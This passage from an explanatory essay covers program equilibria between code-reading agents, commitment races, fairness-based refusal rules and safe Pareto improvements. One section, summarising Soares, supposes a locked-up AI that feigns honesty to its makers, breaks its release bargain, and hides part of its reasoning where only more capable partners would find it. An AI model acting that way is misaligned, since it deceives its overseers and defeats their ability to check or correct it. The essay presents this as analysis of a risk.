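The programs will find that proof only if it fits within *k* characters. It fits because one general proof covers every large *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* mainly requires writing that number down, and even a very large number is short in binary. Suppose the general proof takes 1,000,000 characters and adapting it takes 50 characters for each binary digit of *k*. If *k* is 1,002,000, which has 20 binary digits, the whole proof takes 1,001,000 characters. This is less than *k*, so both programs find it.

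Nobody has calculated how large the proof-length limit *k* must be to guarantee cooperation. Löb's argument requires the system to verify that one of its own proofs exists, and this verification takes more characters than the proof itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, assume that the verification's length grows only in proportion to the proof's. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their own system, in which the length may grow as the sixteenth power. The weaker bound is enough for the argument to work, because the system only has to verify proofs whose length depends on the logarithm of *k*, and any power of a logarithm eventually falls below *k*. But (log₂ *k*)¹⁶ falls below *k* only when *k* is above about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, but a theorem about "sufficiently large" limits does not guarantee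 cooperation at limits anyone could use in practice.

The search is also impractically slow if a program checks every string, since an alphabet of 50 characters gives about 10³⁴ strings of length 20. Critch, Dennis and Russell assume this kind of search for simplicity, and expect their results to hold for the faster methods that real theorem provers use.

Critch's result applies to any two programs that each cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, as long as each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code. They need this allowance because longer programs generally take longer to reason about. The two programs do not have to be copies or have the same limit on proof length. If both limits are large enough, Bill's program and Rose's will cooperate even if they are written in different languages.

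### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot, which stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule. It searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. It is the limited version of the trusting program described earlier, whose copies defect against each other.

Critch and colleagues prove that CupodBot never betrays anyone, since it defects only when it has a sound proof that its opponent defects. Other agents can still betray it, however. With a proof limit of *k* = 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot and loses 1, because proving that even this simple opponent defects takes more than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

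Critch and colleagues asked what DupocBot and CupodBot do when they meet. The properties just described rule out only the outcome in which DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. Both could still cooperate, both could defect, or DupocBot could defect while CupodBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues answer the question with an argument from symmetry. They use a proof system, S, which consists of PA and two extra symbols for the moves C and D. Its one additional axiom states that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The argument then runs as follows:

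1. Take any proof in S and exchange C and D throughout. The result is still a valid proof, and it has the same length. The axioms of PA do not mention the moves, and S includes the extra axiom in both orders.
2. Exchange C and D throughout DupocBot's code. "Defect unless there is a proof of cooperation" becomes "cooperate unless there is a proof of defection", which is CupodBot.
3. When the two play, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Exchanging C and D turns one statement into the other, so with equal limits, either both searches succeed or both fail.
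4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is false. Since S is sound, this cannot happen.
5. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and their payoffs are 3 and −1.

Unlike the result for two DupocBots, this one holds for every *k*, including small ones. A higher search limit does not protect CupodBot if DupocBot's limit rises with it.

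The third step depends on how S refers to programs. S can mention a program only through a number that encodes it, and swapping the letters C and D in S would leave an ordinary number unchanged. The sentence would then still be about DupocBot when it should be about CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues solve this by using the same number for both programs and adding an instruction, written with the symbols C and D, for recovering the right one, so that swapping the symbols also swaps the programs.

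The result is therefore specific to their system. If a system fixed C as 0 and D as 1, swapping the letters could turn an axiom into a false statement. A proof that one program cooperates would then not automatically give an equally short proof that another defects, and the argument would fail at its first step. The programs might still make the same moves, but proving it would require a different argument.

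### Checking the results by machine

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, because small differences in what a program searches for can reverse its behaviour. For example, the program DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues gave an example in which it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues show that with a large enough limit it defects against everybody. In standard logic, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID does not cooperate. So if there is a proof that DIMCID defects, it can extend this into a proof of that statement, and it defects. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that there is a proof that DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does.

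To guard against such mistakes, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their system, programs and theorems in Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. This took about two months and 159,000 lines of code. About 96,000 of those lines prove a single step, that S can verify its own proofs with a limited increase in length. As far as the team knows, nobody had previously formalised this theory for programs with limits on their proofs.

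AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. This does not make the theorems less reliable, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. But it cannot check whether the definitions describe the intended programs. Readers have to do that themselves, and Duclaux and colleagues reduce the task to ten definitions. They determined what the programs do by proving what each search would find, because running the searches to completion would be impractical.

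### When a search fails

The formalisation covers twelve programs, which make 78 pairings if each also plays itself. It settles 69 of them. The other nine depend on how long it takes to prove that a search has failed.

When a program searches every string of up to *k* characters for a proof and finds none, S can prove that the search failed by going through the same strings, but that proof may be much longer than *k*. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most *k* characters, that it defects against a copy of itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects. The statement "This program defects against its copy" is therefore true but has no proof of *k* characters or fewer. A short proof that the search failed would give a short proof of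 this statement, so the search's failure has no short proof either.

This can make DupocBot defect against an opponent that cooperates only because a search failed, though it doesn't put DupocBot itself at risk. CupodTrollBot, for instance, searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. If DupocBot can prove this within its own limit, both get 2. If the proof is too long, DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodTrollBot loses 1.

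Duclaux and colleagues trace all nine cases to what they call the bounded consistency problem. Let Con(*n*) be the statement that no proof in S of length *n* or less ends in a contradiction. S can prove Con(*n*) for each particular *n*. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the length of the proof must grow at least as fast as some positive power of *n*, but apparently no one knows whether about *n* symbols are enough. If DupocBot could prove within *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, S could prove Con(*n*) in about *k* symbols for some *n* close to *k*. Showing that DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot would therefore also solve a difficult problem in logic.

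The same problem affects PrudentBot, which requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. DupocBot defects against DefectBot because its search fails, so PrudentBot has to prove that the search failed. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues formalise, both of PrudentBot's checks use S and have the same limit. For large *k*, this version still exploits CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. Whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with its own copies depends on the open problem. Each player gets 2 if the proof fits within the limit and 0 if it doesn't.

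Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for limited programs with suitable parameters, but Critch and colleagues were less certain that existing results were enough to show this. The difficulty comes partly from requiring every search to use S. The unlimited PrudentBot avoided it by using PA+1 for its second check, and a limited version should be able to do something similar. If the program has to stay within S, it could instead allow much longer proofs for the second check, but the time needed to search every candidate proof grows exponentially with *k*.

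### Simulating the opponent

A program can avoid proofs by simulating its opponent. The program described earlier does this, cooperating outright with probability ε and otherwise copying its simulated opponent's move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) calls it the ε-grounded Fair Bot, which we shorten to GroundedBot.

When two GroundedBots meet, the chain of simulations contains 1/ε programs on average. A constant defector averages 3ε against GroundedBot, which loses ε:

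| ε | Average length of the chain | DefectBot's average payoff | GroundedBot's average loss to DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 66.7% | 1.5 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

A player who cooperates with GroundedBot gets 2, while one who always defects gets 3ε on average, so constant defection is no better as long as ε is at most 2/3. If a program cooperates with probability *r*, GroundedBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*r*, and the program's average payoff is 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*r*. When ε is below 2/3, this is highest at *r* = 1, so defecting only some of the time does not help either. Two GroundedBots therefore form an equilibrium, although both can be exploited.

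The choice of ε is thus a tradeoff between running time and safety. GroundedBot also has no fixed stopping time. It finishes with probability 1, but when ε is 1 per cent, about one chain in 150 contains more than 500 programs. No opponent can betray DupocBot, and it always stops after checking a fixed number of strings, but that number may be astronomically large.

Simulation also works when the opponent's code is hard to understand. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that proving anything useful about a large neural network's output may be impossible, but anyone with a copy can run it. Critch and colleagues argue that proof-based programs need not be slower in general. A program could start with hypotheses that, if true, would end the circle of programs reasoning about each other, instead of working through it one simulation at a time.

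Players can cooperate without agreeing on a method in advance. Oesterheld shows that GroundedBot and DupocBot cooperate with each other, much as two copies of DupocBot do. If there is a proof that GroundedBot cooperates, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does GroundedBot, since it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move. So if GroundedBot provably cooperates, it cooperates, and by Löb's theorem it follows that GroundedBot cooperates.

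PrudentBot usually checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot. GroundedBot fails this check because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so Oesterheld requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and GroundedBot then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. Otherwise, PrudentBot defects and gets an average payoff of 3ε. Oesterheld mostly leaves limits on proof length out of these proofs, but notes that such limits matter more for PrudentBot than for DupocBot.

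### What simulation can enforce

GroundedBot does not extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations. This is more than one when ε is below 50 per cent, so the number of simulations tends to grow without end.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by having each program first draw a random "time step". At the first step, a program just makes a move. At any later step, it simulates all the players at earlier steps and responds to their moves as if in a repeated game. The simulations have to end because each one runs at an earlier step than the program that started it. They still multiply, and if the programs don't store results, the average running time is infinite when at least two of them have an ε below 50 per cent. Most of the simulations are duplicates,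 so storing the results makes the average running time finite, and it then grows only as a power of 1/ε.

If the programs also share a source of randomness, they can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players could produce together and that gives each of them more than their threat point. Without it, they can sustain fewer of these combinations, because a program can use its random numbers to defect in such a way that all the simulations of it in a given run show the same move. If it defects with probability *q*, each of the others detects this with probability at most *q*, independently of one another and of what the program actually does. To prevent such defections, the others need punishments that make every value of *q* unprofitable.

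Three pirates dividing 30 pieces of gold cannot always sustain full cooperation by simulating one another. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Two pirates who both hire lawyers can enforce a division that gives everyone 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. Suppose the first pirate defects three quarters of the time. Each of the others detects this and responds by hiring a lawyer three quarters of the time, but because they do so independently, both hire lawyers only nine times in sixteen. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 he gets by cooperating. If the others punish him by defecting instead, he still averages about 10.66. With shared randomness, the others could hire lawyers together and hold him to 9. Without it, no program that relies only on simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game,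 provided it does not punish others by refusing to halt.

The difficulty disappears in games where each move changes everyone's payoffs by fixed amounts, whatever the other players do. The exchange of caps is such a game, because handing over a cap always lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3.

In other games, the outcome depends on how the players use simulation. Suppose Rose has $3 and can keep it or send it to Bill, which doubles it. Bill can then keep all $6 or return $4, leaving himself $2. If Rose's program simulates Bill's once and sends the money only if he returns the $4, Bill can profit by keeping everything a quarter of the time. Rose then sends the money three quarters of the time, and Bill averages $3 when she does. His overall average is $2.25, more than the $2 he would get by always returning the $4. But if Rose's program runs two independent simulations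 and sends the money only if Bill returns the $4 in both, the same strategy earns him about $1.69, and he does best by always returning it. This arrangement works because Bill's program does not need to simulate Rose's, so hers can run his as often as she likes. It is not yet known exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

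## Does the protection extend to bargaining and rival commitments?

FairBot works because its programmer knew in advance which outcome counted as cooperation. Many negotiations have several cooperative outcomes, and each side prefers a different one. Sceptics argue that safety from betrayal in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence of safety in these cases, because two players can both want an agreement and still lose everything by fighting over its terms.

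### Several ways to cooperate

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can yield or dare. Let the payoffs be these:

| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **You yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You dare** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the game of Chicken, you do best to dare if the other driver yields and to yield if they dare, so neither move dominates. Both outcomes in which one driver dares and the other yields are equilibria.

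A FairBot for Chicken would yield if it found a proof that its opponent yields, and dare otherwise. Two such programs yield to each other and get 3 each, by the same use of Löb's theorem as before, and no opponent can dare while one of them yields. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot loses nothing by defecting against DefectBot, because cooperating would have been worse. In Chicken, however, daring against a program that always dares gets FairBot 0, when yielding would have got it 1. A program that yielded to the darer would get the 1, but it would give the darer 4, which is more than the 3 that drivers get by yielding to each other. This would reward people for submitting programs that always dare.

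Bill faces a similar problem in the exchange of caps if Rose insists on her coin toss, which gives him a poor bargain that is still better than nothing. Being safe from betrayal does not determine whether he should accept.

Conditional programs can also fail to agree even when any of several agreements would have been better than none. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two people whose AI assistants arrange a meeting. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

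A flexible program might demand its owner's favourite meeting slot but give way to an opponent that always demands the other slot. If each person thinks the other has probably submitted this flexible program, each does best to submit a program that always demands their own favourite. The meeting then never happens, even though both programs could read each other's code.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents who can choose when to commit and who look only at the expected consequences of their actions, ignoring how their options came about. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Each therefore gains by committing before the other does. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

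Suppose that uncommitted players yield to each other and to anyone who has visibly committed to daring. If the other player commits with probability *c*, committing gets you 4(1 − *c*) on average, and waiting gets you 3(1 − *c*) + *c*, or 3 − 2*c*, so committing is better whenever *c* is below one half. If both players commit half the time, neither can gain by committing more or less often. They then crash in a quarter of their games and average 2 each, when they would get 3 each if neither ever committed.

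Schelling's house buyer and seller can lose their sale in the same way. Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to what an agent knows when it commits. An agent that binds itself before learning anything about its rival has moved first in his sense, even if the rival bound itself a year earlier.

He imagines two AIs that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anybody who bullies them. One treats a demand as bullying if it goes beyond the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, each takes the other for a bully, and they are locked into a war.

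Kokotajlo argues that even if intelligent agents foresee this, they may not wait, because each benefits individually from committing before the others do, although they would benefit collectively from waiting. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but people can seldom bind themselves for life, whereas a program can do so by rewriting its own code. He is unsure whether such races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify more thought.

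Derek Parfit described a small race of this sort in 1984. Two people share an island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One becomes someone who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. She ends her slavery by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which works only because he never thought to threaten that he would disregard such a change. He later forgets that she has changed and threatens her over a coconut. She refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit concludes, much as MacAskill does about FDT, that it was rational for her to acquire the disposition but that her last act was still irrational.

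### Why being updateless does not end the race

An updateless agent is still vulnerable, even though it need not give in when it learns that a rival has committed. Its policy was best only according to its earlier beliefs, including those about the rival's policy. Suppose that Bill and Rose are both updateless, and that each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will commit to daring. Committing is then worth 2.8 to each of them and waiting is worth 2.4, so both commit and both get 0.

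Neither agent has made a mistake by the standard of updateless choice. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) makes the general point that a strategy can be the best one given an agent's uncertainty when choosing it, and still leave the agent worse off in fact. Intelligent agents may therefore get into conflicts even though every conflict wastes something they could have shared.

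If Bill and Rose computed the same decision function, FDT would treat their choices as logically dependent. Each would compare a payoff of 3 if both wait with 0 if both commit, and so would wait. But parties to a bargain usually want different things and have different histories, so they have less reason to treat their choices as dependent in this way.

Learning more before they decide can also leave them worse off. If Bill knows that Rose will look at his policy and respond sensibly, he commits to daring, and she yields and gets 1. If she had committed to daring without looking, and he had known it, he would have yielded and she would have got 4. Looking gives her accurate information and saves her from a crash, but Bill benefits because he knows she will act on what she sees. Thinking hard about what he will probably do can weaken her position in the same way if he can predict her conclusion.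 Each of them therefore has a reason to settle on a policy early, when they know least.

Yudkowsky objects that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they will respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. His critics agree, but reply that the agent must still decide in advance, using the beliefs it has then, which of its moves may depend on what it learns. If Rose lets her move depend on Bill's, she avoids crashes but invites him to bully her. If she does not, she deters some bullies and crashes into the rest. The better policy depends on how many bullies of each kind she expects to meet, and two agents with different expectations may choose policies that clash.

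An agent could compromise by ignoring observations, as an updateless agent does, while letting further calculation change its policy. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but a rival that refuses to let calculation change its own policy could still take advantage of it. Rose could also wear a blindfold, which removes Bill's reason to throw out his steering wheel, but only if he knows that she cannot see him. She also gives up her chance to swerve in response if he dares anyway.

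Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only between agents who would behave foolishly when facing a committed opponent. Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that it has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky accepts that he does not know how to derive a solution from first principles, but he thinks he knows some of the properties it must have.

### No guarantee of good treatment

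An FDT agent cooperates only if doing so gets it more of what it wants, which is why it defects against CooperateBot. Soares argued in 2022 that people who expect to bargain from a weak position misunderstand the theory if they hope a powerful FDT agent would therefore offer them decent terms.

His main example is an AI that wants only paperclips. Its makers have locked it up and offer to release it if it will leave them half the universe. Suppose the probability that they release it is *h* if it is the kind of AI that keeps such bargains, and *t* if it is the kind that breaks them. Keeping the bargain then gives the AI an expected *h*/2 of the universe, while breaking it gives *t*. The AI will keep the bargain only if *h* is more than twice *t*, so its makers have to be good at telling the two kinds apart.

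The AI's makers may instead reason that it looks about 50 per cent likely to keep its word, and that an even chance of half the universe is better than anything else they can expect. Soares points out that treacherous AIs would pass this test as easily as honest ones, so *t* equals *h* and the AI does best to keep everything. The AI also has an incentive to appear honest whether or not it is. It could hide part of its reasoning where only more capable trading partners would find it, and so deal honestly with them while cheating its makers.

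Soares's argument concerns people who cannot understand the agent they are dealing with, so it does not show that agents able to predict one another would treat each other badly. It does show that following FDT does not by itself make an agent care about others. If a powerful agent can predict that you will accept a tiny share, FDT gives it no reason to offer you more.

### Refusing unfair offers at random

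The most developed remedy from FDT's defenders is to make unfair demands unprofitable. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers two agents who know each other's source code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over the four rounds, each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

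Suppose you find that your opponent will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and your opponent 14. This is better for you than 8, but if others can tell that you would accept it, they will never offer you anything better. Yudkowsky would refuse this bargain but accept one that gave him 10 and his opponent 11, although both could have had 12. The opponent gains nothing by insisting on those terms, so accepting them does not encourage anyone to insist. His rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have from a fair one.

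Yudkowsky has since defended a version of this rule that uses chance. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. She always accepts an offer of $5 or more. If the proposer tries to keep more than $5, she accepts just rarely enough that he expects to get less than $5. With suitable probabilities, these are the results:

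| Proposer tries to keep | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 82% | $4.92 | $3.28 | $1.80 |
| $7 | 70% | $4.90 | $2.10 | $3.00 |
| $8 | 61% | $4.88 | $1.22 | $3.90 |
| $9 | 54% | $4.86 | $0.54 | $4.60 |

A proposer who knows this rule does best to offer half. Rejecting every offer below $5 would deter low offers just as well, but the responder would then get nothing from someone who offered $4 by honest mistake. Under the random rule, she averages $3.28 from that offer.

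Rose could use the same rule in Chicken. If Bill commits to daring, she yields 74 per cent of the time and dares otherwise. Bill averages 2.96, slightly less than the 3 he would have got if neither had committed. Rose averages 0.74, compared with 1 if she always yielded and 0 if she always dared.

As in mechanical blackmail, the target needs to refuse only occasionally if carrying out the threat would harm the threatener far more than he stands to gain. If it would do him little harm, she has to refuse nearly every time.

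The rule deters only people who learn of it before they commit. If Bill threw out his steering wheel while he still expected Rose always to yield, her rule comes too late to deter him, and she loses 0.26 on average by following it. Defenders say that nobody would rationally threaten someone who follows such a rule. Critics reply that Bill didn't know she followed it when he chose, and that his choice may have been a good one given what he believed. To be sure of deterring him, Rose would have to adopt the rule and make it known before he committed, so she would again be racing him to commit first.

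### When the players disagree about what is fair

Random refusal also requires the responder to know what a fair share is. Yudkowsky assumes that a definition of fairness is already available and calls it "magical".

Suppose Bill and Rose are dividing $10. Bill thinks $5 each is fair, while Rose thinks she should have $6 because she did more of the work. If Rose proposes to keep $6, Bill accepts 82 per cent of the time, and together they lose $1.80 on average. If Bill proposes an even split, Rose might accept 79 per cent of the time, so that he averages $3.95, just under the $4 she thinks is his fair share. Together they then lose $2.10 on average, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

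In both cases, the proposer would have done slightly better by accepting the responder's idea of fairness. Rose would have got $5 instead of $4.92, and Bill $4 instead of $3.95. This would still be true if Rose thought she deserved $9. Bill would get $1 by agreeing with her, and a little less than $1 on average by proposing an even split. Random refusal therefore makes it unprofitable to demand more than the responder considers fair, but it does not protect anyone from a responder whose idea of fairness is extreme. An agent could gain by adopting a self-serving idea of fairness early and letting others discover it.

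Yudkowsky's original proposal is meant to limit the waste. Each player lists the outcome they consider fair, followed by outcomes that are increasingly worse for the other side and usually for themselves too. A list might run from 100 each to 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. Unless somebody's views of fairness are very skewed, the players should find an outcome both can accept. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) develops a formal version in which each player has a set of outcomes where they don't feel exploited.

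A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested an even less wasteful rule, which gives each player exactly what the other thinks that player deserves. If you think that 12 each is fair, and your opponent thinks that you should get 11 and it should get 13, you would get 11 and your opponent 12. This is better for both than the 10 and 11 that Yudkowsky was willing to accept. But your view of fairness now has no effect on your own payoff, so you could threaten to lower your opinion of what the opponent deserves and carry out the threat without losing anything. Yudkowsky's version discourages this by reducing both players' payoffs when they disagree.

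With rules like these, Kokotajlo's two AIs might avoid an all-out war but lose part of what they could have shared. However, an agent could also apply the idea to fairness itself and punish anyone whose notion of it differs from its own. Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents not to do this, because they would gain nothing from an opponent who ignored the punishment. An agent that expects its opponents to adapt might reasonably disagree, so the outcome again depends on what each side believed before they met.

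### Conditional commitments and disclosure

Bill and Rose could avoid clashing commitments by making theirs conditional on each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention that countries might write climate bills that take effect only if other countries' bills meet certain terms. The folk theorems of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues show that commitments like these can support many combinations of payoffs.

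*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that this leaves the players to agree on one combination. To judge a proposal, each has to consider what would happen without it. If Bill and Rose are each 80 per cent sure that the other will yield, each expects 3.2 from daring and turns down an agreement to yield, which would give each of them 3. They may also pretend to be more confident than they are to get better terms.

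A compulsory delay before commitments become binding might help, because each player could withdraw its announced commitment after seeing the other's. But everyone would have to accept the delay, and deciding whether to withdraw could start a new race to commit.

Private information is another obstacle. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 1. One state knows it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The other thinks the chance is 60 per cent and offers 6. The stronger state expects 7 from a war, so it refuses, and the war gives the weaker state an expected payoff of 1. Dividing the territory 8 to 2 would have been better for both.

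The stronger state could try to prove its strength by revealing its hidden weapons, but the weaker state could then prepare for them. Conditional disclosure is meant to solve this. The stronger state's program reveals the information only to a program whose code guarantees an 8 to 2 division if the information is correct. This works only if the weaker state can verify the information and cannot copy it for another purpose. The states must also agree on how the division should depend on the odds of winning, so they may argue about which formula is fair instead of which division is fair.

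### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed looking for "safe" Pareto improvements, which are changes that would be Pareto improvements however the players would otherwise have played. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead. Each party has the same chance of winning the lottery as it had of winning the war, and both avoid the losses from fighting.

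Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct such improvements with token games. The players write down moves that have no effect in themselves, after binding themselves to act in the real game according to what they have both written. The real game in their main example is a version of Chicken in which the second driver has an extra move, conceding:

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
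| **First dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **First swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that he would never concede in ordinary play. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6. The drivers can agree to use this move and share the proceeds. This gives them a token game with the following payoffs:

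| | Second writes "dare" | Second writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **First writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **First writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the first dares, the second swerves, and the first pays the second 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. If the first driver writes "swerve", the second again swerves and receives a larger payment. If both write "dare", they use a random device that makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each.

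The token game replaces every original payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5, which never lowers a payoff. It also preserves the drivers' incentives, so in both games daring is better than swerving only if the other driver dares less than one time in six. If the drivers play the token game as they would have played the original, each gains or at least does no worse, whatever either expected to happen. They do not have to agree on who would have won or on what is fair.

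This argument assumes that players never choose strictly dominated moves and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It also assumes that they can jointly make binding commitments and that a better outcome is available than the ones they would ordinarily reach.

The version of Chicken at the start of this section fails the last condition. Both drivers get 3 if they yield, and no outcome has a higher total, so any safe improvement must leave that outcome unchanged. To keep the incentives the same, it could then only stretch or shrink the other payoffs around 3. Stretching them would give a driver who yields to a darer less than 1, and shrinking them would give the darer less than 4. Either change makes somebody worse off, even if the drivers can pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an outsider who buys from the players a contract that pays out according to how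 the token game ends. With such a buyer, a safe improvement exists in almost any game in which the total payoff varies with the outcome.

They also tested their methods on randomly generated games. When players could pay each other, safe improvements were larger and substantially more frequent than with earlier methods. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, found that in some settings it is computationally hard even to determine whether a safe improvement exists. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea more broadly, to people who can choose which of several games others will play. They may be able to tell that one version of Chicken is better for everyone than another without predicting how anyone will play either version.

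### Renegotiation and its effect on demands

DiGiovanni and colleagues adapt safe improvements to program games. Each player submits a default program and a list of improvements she would accept. If the opponent's program has the same structure, her program computes what the two defaults would do. If the result is wasteful and both players' lists replace it with the same better outcome, the programs produce that outcome. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the meeting example, both players might agree that if their assistants demand different slots, they will meet in slot 3, which gives each player 1 instead of 0.

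DiGiovanni and colleagues show that being willing to renegotiate does not weaken a player's position, provided she is certain that opponents will not punish it. Not punishing it means that an opponent who does not end up renegotiating with her treats her program exactly as they would have treated her default. Under similar assumptions, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least to the lowest payoff she would receive in any efficient outcome, one that cannot be improved for one player without harming the other. In the meeting example and in our Chicken, that payoff is 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this. Their model assumes that programs can read each other exactly and always halt.

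The guarantee makes each conflict less costly, but it could also make conflicts more common. Return to the commitment race, and suppose that two drivers who have both committed will renegotiate to a payoff of *x* each instead of crashing. Committing now pays whenever the other driver commits with probability below 1/(2 − *x*). If both commit exactly that often, they do as follows:

| Payoff when both commit | How often each commits | Average payoff |
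|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |

When renegotiation guarantees 1, committing is never worse than waiting and is usually better. Both drivers therefore commit every time and get 1, half what they averaged when a clash meant a crash. This does not contradict the theorem, since each driver gets at least 1. The theorem compares a default program with a version that will renegotiate, but it does not cover which defaults people will choose once they expect renegotiation. The token game avoids this problem by leaving the incentive to dare unchanged, but ordinary Chicken has no such improvement unless an outsider takes part.

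The work is still at an early stage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, the centre held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies might make safe improvements more likely, and outside participants stressed that the concepts needed more clarification. The centre published a research agenda on the subject in April.

Players could try to prevent inflated demands by renegotiating only with opponents who would have demanded the same amount without any prospect of renegotiation. This is difficult to check even with full access to source code, because the code shows what a program demands but not what its author would have written if she had expected no renegotiation.

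## What remains with partial transparency and mixed populations

The programs in the earlier sections could read or run their opponent's entire code. People, firms and most software learn much less about each other before they act. They may still learn enough to cooperate, depending on how often they mistake a defector for a cooperator.

### How much detection is enough

Suppose that everyone in a large population hands over their cap unless they can tell that their partner will keep hers. They never mistake each other for defectors, so they always exchange caps and get 2 each. If a defector joins them, each partner detects her with probability *d* and, if he does, keeps his cap. She gets 0 when he keeps it and 3 when he doesn't, for an average of 3(1 − *d*). Defecting therefore no longer gets her more than 2 once *d* reaches 1/3.

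This threshold equals what an undetected defector gains over mutual cooperation (here 1) divided by what she gains over mutual defection (here 3). In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin Prisoner's Dilemma, those gains are $1,000 and $1,000,000, so detecting one defector in a thousand would be enough.

Now suppose that people also mistake a cooperator for a defector with probability *f*, independently of each other. Two cooperators then each hand over a cap with probability 1 − *f* and average 2(1 − *f*). Defecting stops paying when *d* reaches (1 + 2*f*)/3:

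| False alarms | Cooperators' average | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 40% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 67% |

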